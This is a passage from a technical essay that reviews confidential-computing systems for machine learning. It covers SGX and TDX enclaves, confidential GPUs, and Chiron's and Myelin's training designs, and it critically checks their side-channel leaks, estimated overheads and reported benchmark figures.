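They were right about 256 MB, which Intel says was the maximum before the third generation of its Xeon Scalable server processors. That generation came out in 2021, two years after the paper, and supported up to 512 GB of protected memory per processor, more than 5,000 times what Occlumency had. Intel lists some third-generation SGX chips with 8 GB or 64 GB, while all the Xeon 6 processors on its list have 512 GB. Even 8 GB would hold any of Occlumency's eight models without paging, so partitioned convolution is no longer necessary on these servers.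 The trade-off for the larger memory was the weaker encryption that De Meulemeester and colleagues exploited.

Intel dropped SGX from its Core desktop processors, the kind Occlumency ran on. It is now phasing SGX out of servers too, although Tom's Hardware reports that Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s.

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured how much slower a large model runs in an SGX enclave when memory is plentiful. They ran Meta's language model Llama 2 on a server with two 32-core Xeon processors. On one processor, the 7-billion-parameter version was 4.80 to 6.15 per cent slower than the native baseline. Its weights take about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, roughly 14 times as much memory as VGG-16 needed in total, yet the slowdown was far smaller than Occlumency's.

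That result depended on giving the enclave as much EPC as possible and running on one processor. When the work was spread over both processors, SGX's overhead rose to as much as 230 per cent. Each processor reaches its own memory faster than the other's, but memory appears to an enclave as a single block, so the system may place all the data in one processor's memory. The link between the processors also encrypts the data that crosses it. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, did not fit in one processor's memory in the tests.

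With TDX, the overhead on one processor was 5.51 to 10.68 per cent. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to use, but the user has to trust a whole operating system inside the virtual machine.

### GPUs with confidential computing

Lee and colleagues could not use a GPU because SGX protects only the CPU, and they left protected GPUs to future research. Nvidia has since added a confidential computing mode to its data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100. In this mode, the GPU works with a protected virtual machine, and the two encrypt all data they exchange.

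Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Chrapek and colleagues found that confidential mode reduced an H100's throughput by 4 to 8 per cent on Llama 2, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports similar results for the newer H200. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses with two other language models. Users waited 21.8 and 27.8 per cent longer for the first word of an answer, and throughput fell by 15.0 and 17.5 per cent relative to the unprotected GPU, the baseline used for the other slowdowns here. The paper gives the throughput drops as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides the difference by the slower, confidential figure.

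Software probably explains much of this variation. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, tested Nvidia's newer B200 and found performance losses of 1 to 3 per cent with a well-configured system, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software settings. Calculations on the GPU were hardly any slower. The delay came from sending the processor's instructions through an encrypted channel, which added about 12 microseconds to each one. In a synthetic test that sent 181 instructions for each step of text generation, confidential mode made the step 2.41 times slower. When they bundled the instructions and sent them all at once, the step was 4 per cent slower. Confidential mode reduced performance by 10 to 13 per cent when training on eight GPUs, because the GPUs constantly exchange data and have to encrypt it.

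Not all of these GPUs protect as much as an SGX enclave did. Chrapek and colleagues point out that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted, so its protection relies on an attacker being unable to read the memory chips inside the GPU package. They expected the next generation to close this gap. They also found that a protected CPU can be cheaper for a small model with few simultaneous requests. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, renting a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per word generated as renting a CPU with TDX, and the costs were equal at about 128 requests per batch.

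## Running times obtained without the required hardware

Chiron and Myelin also report running times, but these are weaker evidence than the measurements above. Chiron estimates part of its running time because the system needed processor instructions that no chip on sale had. Myelin names a chip that does not appear to support SGX.

### Training with code the customer cannot read

The company that supplies Chiron's training code keeps it secret, so the customer can't check that it is data-oblivious, or even that it doesn't copy the data out of the enclave. Hunt and colleagues therefore confine it in Ryoan, a sandbox whose own code is public, so the customer can trust the sandbox instead. Ryoan builds on Native Client, which checks a program's machine code before loading it and rejects anything that could bypass the sandbox. The confined code can then reach the outside world only through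 functions that Ryoan provides. Ryoan itself runs inside the enclave, where the operating system can't tamper with it.

Theano, a popular machine-learning library at the time, complicated this arrangement because it speeds up training by generating, compiling and running C code for each new model. Ryoan has to check code before loading it, so it can't let the company's program produce machine code freely. Hunt and colleagues put Theano and a compiler inside the enclave but outside the sandbox. The company's program sends Theano a description of the model, which Theano turns into training code. The customer has to trust Theano as well, but its code is public.

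They took Theano out of the sandbox because Native Client's developers had reported slowdowns of up to 43 per cent on standard benchmarks, although keeping it inside would have left the customer with less code to trust. They also had to replace the usual compiler, gcc, because they could not stop it from writing files, which the operating system would have seen.

A training enclave goes through these steps:

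1. The company's code starts up. It can still use the network and the disk, for example to fetch its latest settings.
2. It asks for the customer's data. From then on, Ryoan blocks its access to both.
3. It examines the data and chooses a model, perhaps a support vector machine for one customer and a neural network for another. It passes the description to Theano.
4. It feeds the data to the training code in batches, and can look at the model's progress to decide when to stop.
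5. Chiron encrypts the finished model with a key that only the customer knows.

The company may store the encrypted model, but only a query enclave can decrypt it, and only the customer can send queries to that enclave. The customer attaches the model's expected hash to each query, which stops the company from substituting an older version. If the images need secret preparation, such as rescaling, the company's code for that runs in another Ryoan sandbox, and Chiron pads or cuts the answers to a fixed size.

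### Exchanging updates on a timer

Training in one enclave is slow, so Chiron splits the data among several. Each trains its own copy of the model on its share of the data and sends its parameter changes to a separate enclave, the parameter server, which combines them and sends back the current values.

The messages are encrypted, but the operating system can see when an enclave sends one. If each enclave sent its changes after finishing a batch, the company's code could pause before finishing to signal a 1, or not pause to signal a 0. Chiron prevents this by making every message the same size and sending them on a timer. A separate thread sleeps for a set time, exchanges parameters, and repeats, whatever the training code is doing. The timer relies on the operating system's clock, which is safe because the operating system can't see the data and so can't make the clock depend on it.

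Chiron must also ensure that the machine's owner hasn't secretly added extra copies of an enclave. The parameter server generates a random number and passes it to its training enclaves. The customer compares the numbers the enclaves report and sends no data if they differ. The server also checks that every training enclave has received the same customer's public key.

### What the company's code can still leak

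Hunt and colleagues acknowledge several ways around the sandbox. The company's code controls the number of training iterations, and the machine's owner can observe roughly how long training takes. Choosing among 1,024 lengths would convey ten bits about the data. The code can also send one fixed-size message to the other enclaves so that they agree on a model, and the timing of that message can carry information. Refusing to finish or producing a deliberately inaccurate model can also carry information. Hunt and colleagues estimate that these channels can leak dozens of bits. They suggest padding or rounding the running times, but their prototype does neither.

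Dozens of bits is a small part of a dataset, but memory accesses could leak far more. The enclave code that Xu and colleagues attacked leaked by accident, whereas here the company may have written the code and may also control the operating system. Its code could touch one memory page to send a 1 and another to send a 0, while the operating system records the page faults. Hunt and colleagues say that untrusted code can leak bits this way, but don't estimate how fast. If each fault took 10 microseconds, about three times what they measured for the enclave exit alone, leaking a small colour image of 3,072 bytes would take a quarter of a second.

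This seems to me the most serious weakness in Chiron's design, because the companies that would do this are the dishonest ones the sandbox exists to stop.

### Estimating the cost of an enclave

In the first version of SGX, an enclave's contents were mostly fixed before it started running. Chiron generates and loads code after seeing the customer's data. This requires the second version's instructions for changing a running enclave's memory layout, but no publicly available processor had those instructions.

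Hunt and colleagues ran Chiron on ordinary machines and added the estimated cost of SGX. A modified Linux kernel counted each event that would have caused an enclave exit. They had measured the cost of the two kinds of exit on a Skylake laptop with the first version of SGX, and they combined these measurements with guesses for the new instructions. The core of the calculation is:

```
estimated time = measured time
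               + 3.9 microseconds  × explicit exits (system calls)
               + 3.14 microseconds × involuntary exits (page faults, interrupts)
```

A million page faults, for example, add 3.14 seconds. The kernel also flushed the processor's address-translation cache at each enclave exit, as SGX does. This cache stores recently used translations from a program's addresses to physical ones, and the processor has to look them up again after a flush. The measured time includes this slowdown and the time spent copying data into and out of the enclave for system calls.

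As described, the calculation has no charge for encrypting memory, or for the encryption work of EPC paging. This matters most for the larger of the two experiments, which used a subset of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos. Of its 250,000 images, 225,000 were for training, each scaled to 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values:

```
225,000 × 128 × 128 × 3 bytes = 11.06 billion bytes
11.06 billion bytes ÷ 16 enclaves = about 690 MB each
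```

SGX machines of the period reserved 128 MB for all their enclaves together. Hunt and colleagues say that each enclave's share of the data always fitted in enclave memory. This was true on their test machines, which had 16 and 32 GB of ordinary RAM. On SGX hardware, a single uncompressed share would have been more than five times too big. Compression would have helped, but the enclaves on each machine would still have had to share the protected memory, and the tests used only two machines.

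Paging the images might not have slowed training much, since training reads each one once per pass. The model's weights are a bigger problem because every batch needs them. This model had 6 million parameters, which take 24 MB at 4 bytes each. With an average of eight enclaves per machine, the weights alone would take 192 MB, about twice the usable EPC. Lee and colleagues measured a 6.4-fold slowdown before they redesigned their enclave's memory use, which gives some idea of how much paging can slow computation.

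Chiron's design includes a fallback for data that doesn't fit in protected memory, in which the enclave reads the data in chunks at a fixed rate. The experiments did not need this fallback, and their running times are best read as estimates for a machine with plenty of protected memory and encryption that takes no time.

### Chiron's results

In the smaller experiment, Hunt and colleagues trained a nine-layer VGG-type network on the 50,000 training photos of CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, or passes through the data. The table compares ordinary Theano with two versions of Chiron. One exchanges parameters immediately before and after each training iteration, which Hunt and colleagues call the ideal case. The other uses the timer, set to the average length of an iteration.

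| Training enclaves | Ordinary Theano | Chiron, no timer | Chiron, with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.70 hours, 89.56% | 10.07 hours, 89.38% | 9.69 hours, 88.98% |
| 4 | 6.09 hours, 88.89% | 6.86 hours, 88.97% | 6.74 hours, 88.07% |
| 8, on one machine | 3.14 hours, 88.52% | 3.79 hours, 88.28% | 3.73 hours, 81.09% |
| 8, on two machines | 3.18 hours, 88.41% | 3.68 hours, 88.05% | 3.66 hours, 84.63% |

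The percentages are accuracy on new images. Hunt and colleagues summarise the slowdown as 4 to 20 per cent, but that is for the version without the timer, which leaks information because the timing of each message depends on the training code. With the timer, the slowdown ranges from zero for two enclaves to 25 per cent for eight enclaves that exchanged parameters three times as often as in the table. Ordinary Theano also exchanged parameters only once per epoch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running inside an enclave.

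The timer's main cost was accuracy. Suppose an enclave receives the latest parameters, waits a while before starting its next batch, and then waits again to send its changes. In the meantime the other enclaves have moved the shared parameters on, and the late changes correct a model that no longer exists. With eight enclaves on one machine, accuracy fell from 88.28 to 81.09 per cent. Exchanging three times as often brought it back to 86.66 per cent, at the price of more network traffic. (Hunt and colleagues write that the timer can reduce accuracy by up to 6 per cent, but the drop in their own table is 7.2 percentage points.)

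The Chiron paper describes training a version of AlexNet on the ImageNet subset in 16 enclaves, using the more frequent exchange. The text gives a slowdown of 16 per cent, but the table lists 38.85 hours for Chiron and 39.83 hours for the baseline, which would make Chiron slightly faster. In a separate estimate, the cost of renting the processors rises from $36.19 to $43.12, or 19 per cent. I would not rely on any of these three comparisons.

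In the same experiment, the network's top prediction was correct for 52.41 per cent of images, compared with 55.12 per cent for the baseline. Classifying 100,000 images with the trained model took about half a per cent longer, again based on the estimated overheads.

### Compiling the model before it enters the enclave

Myelin avoids Chiron's need for new instructions by compiling the model first. Apache TVM's *Efficient Privacy-Preserving ML Using TVM* (2018), a post by one of Myelin's developers, explains that code in an enclave can't create threads or read files without outside help, so libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow don't run there directly. TVM compiles a model, including its training steps, into a small library that needs no other software. Myelin loads this library into the enclave with about 1,500 lines of supporting code in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors.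 Code outside the enclave coordinates the threads, so one enclave can use all the processor's cores.

Myelin doesn't have to run a compiler in the enclave, and it has less code to check than Chiron. But it is less flexible, because it can't keep the model's design secret from the people who check the code or redesign the model after looking at the data.

### Differential privacy

Chiron lets only the data owner query the finished model. Myelin gives the model to a separate customer, who might be able to extract somebody's record from it. To limit this risk, Hynes and colleagues train with differential privacy, which mathematically bounds how much any one record can affect the result.

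Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are the same except for one record. A training method *M* involves some randomness, so each dataset gives a range of possible models with different probabilities. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible models,

```
Pr[M(D) is in S]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ
```

A small ε means that the two datasets produce almost the same probabilities, so people can learn little from the finished model about whether a given record was included. The δ allows a small additional difference between the probabilities. The guarantee concerns only the effect of including a record. If a study shows that smokers get lung cancer, differential privacy does not prevent people from drawing conclusions about a smoker who never took part.

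Myelin used ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Since *e*⁴ is about 55, an outcome could be up to 55 times as likely with a record as without it, ignoring δ. Someone who initially gave even odds that a patient's record was in the data could, in the worst case, end up about 98 per cent sure. Real attacks usually reveal much less than the bound permits, but the guarantee is still fairly loose. It also applies to single records, so it is weaker for a patient who has several.

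Training normally adjusts the weights by the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Myelin first clips each example's gradient, shortening it if it is longer than a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping limits how far any single example can move the weights, and random noise in proportion to that maximum hides the example's effect.

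Clipping requires a separate gradient for each example. Standard libraries sum the gradients of a whole batch in one operation, so getting them separately usually means running the network once per example. With TVM, Myelin can split that operation in two and clip the gradients in between, which avoids the extra runs. Doing this in an enclave also lets the data's owners check through attestation that the noise was added, according to Apache TVM.

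### Which processor ran Myelin

Hynes and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10. An epoch for a nine-layer VGG network took 6.12 minutes without protection and 6.68 with Myelin, or 9 per cent longer. Accuracy fell from 89.5 to 84.4 per cent. For ResNet-32, a deeper network, the time rose from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes, or 5 per cent, and accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 per cent. An enclave doesn't change the results of arithmetic, so the clipping and noise probably caused nearly all the loss of accuracy.

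The stated processor is an Intel Xeon E5-2690 v4. Intel places the E5-2600 v4 family in the Broadwell generation, which preceded Skylake. Cutress (2015), in *Software Guard Extensions on Specific Skylake CPUs Only*, reported that SGX was new with Skylake and that even some Skylake chips lacked it. Intel's product sheet for the E5-2690 v4 doesn't include SGX among the chip's listed security features. The chip is also missing from Intel's list of SGX processors, though that list may leave out older models.

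Developers can test enclave programs without SGX by using a simulation mode in Intel's software kit, which runs the enclave's code as an ordinary program. Apache TVM's public build file selects this mode unless the user asks for real hardware. Myelin's first author, nhynes, introduced this default in *Update SGX cmake*. The default doesn't show how Hynes and colleagues obtained the published times, and the post about Myelin doesn't mention simulation.

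If Myelin's running times come from the processor named in the paper, they don't include any time for SGX's memory encryption, EPC paging or enclave exits. The 9 and 5 per cent figures would then measure the time added by Myelin's own software, including the clipping, noise and oblivious operators.

### One enclave against four

Hynes and colleagues write that one Myelin enclave was faster and more accurate than four Chiron enclaves. Myelin took 6.68 minutes per epoch and Chiron took 6.74. Chiron's figure matches the 6.74 hours in the table above, which is the total for 60 epochs.

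A difference of 1 per cent means very little here, because Chiron's running time includes estimated delays from enclave exits and comes from a different machine running different software. Comparing the number of enclaves is also misleading, because each Chiron enclave trained on a single thread, while one Myelin enclave could spread its work over 14 cores.

Comparing each system with its own unprotected baseline is fairer. By that measure, Chiron with four enclaves was 11 per cent slower and Myelin was 9 per cent slower, so the two are close, and neither figure includes the full overhead of SGX. The accuracy claim can only refer to Myelin without the privacy noise, because Myelin with noise reached 84.4 per cent, below the 88.07 per cent of Chiron with four enclaves.

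The ranking of Chiron and Myelin also varied. Slides for an undated talk, *Fast & Faster Privacy-Preserving ML in Secure Hardware Enclaves* by Hynes, Cheng and Song, show four Chiron enclaves training the VGG network 16 per cent faster than one Myelin enclave. In the same slides, Myelin took 28 per cent longer than unprotected training for VGG and 10 per cent longer for ResNet-32.

The slides also compare Myelin with Slalom, a system by Tramèr and Boneh that keeps part of a network in an enclave and sends the matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU. Hynes and colleagues quote 35.7 images per second for Slalom and 32.4 for Myelin when classifying images with MobileNet, a light network meant for phones. They attribute Myelin's good result to using several threads and not having to move data between processor and GPU. They may be right, but Slalom's figure includes the overhead of SGX, and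 it is unclear whether Myelin's does.
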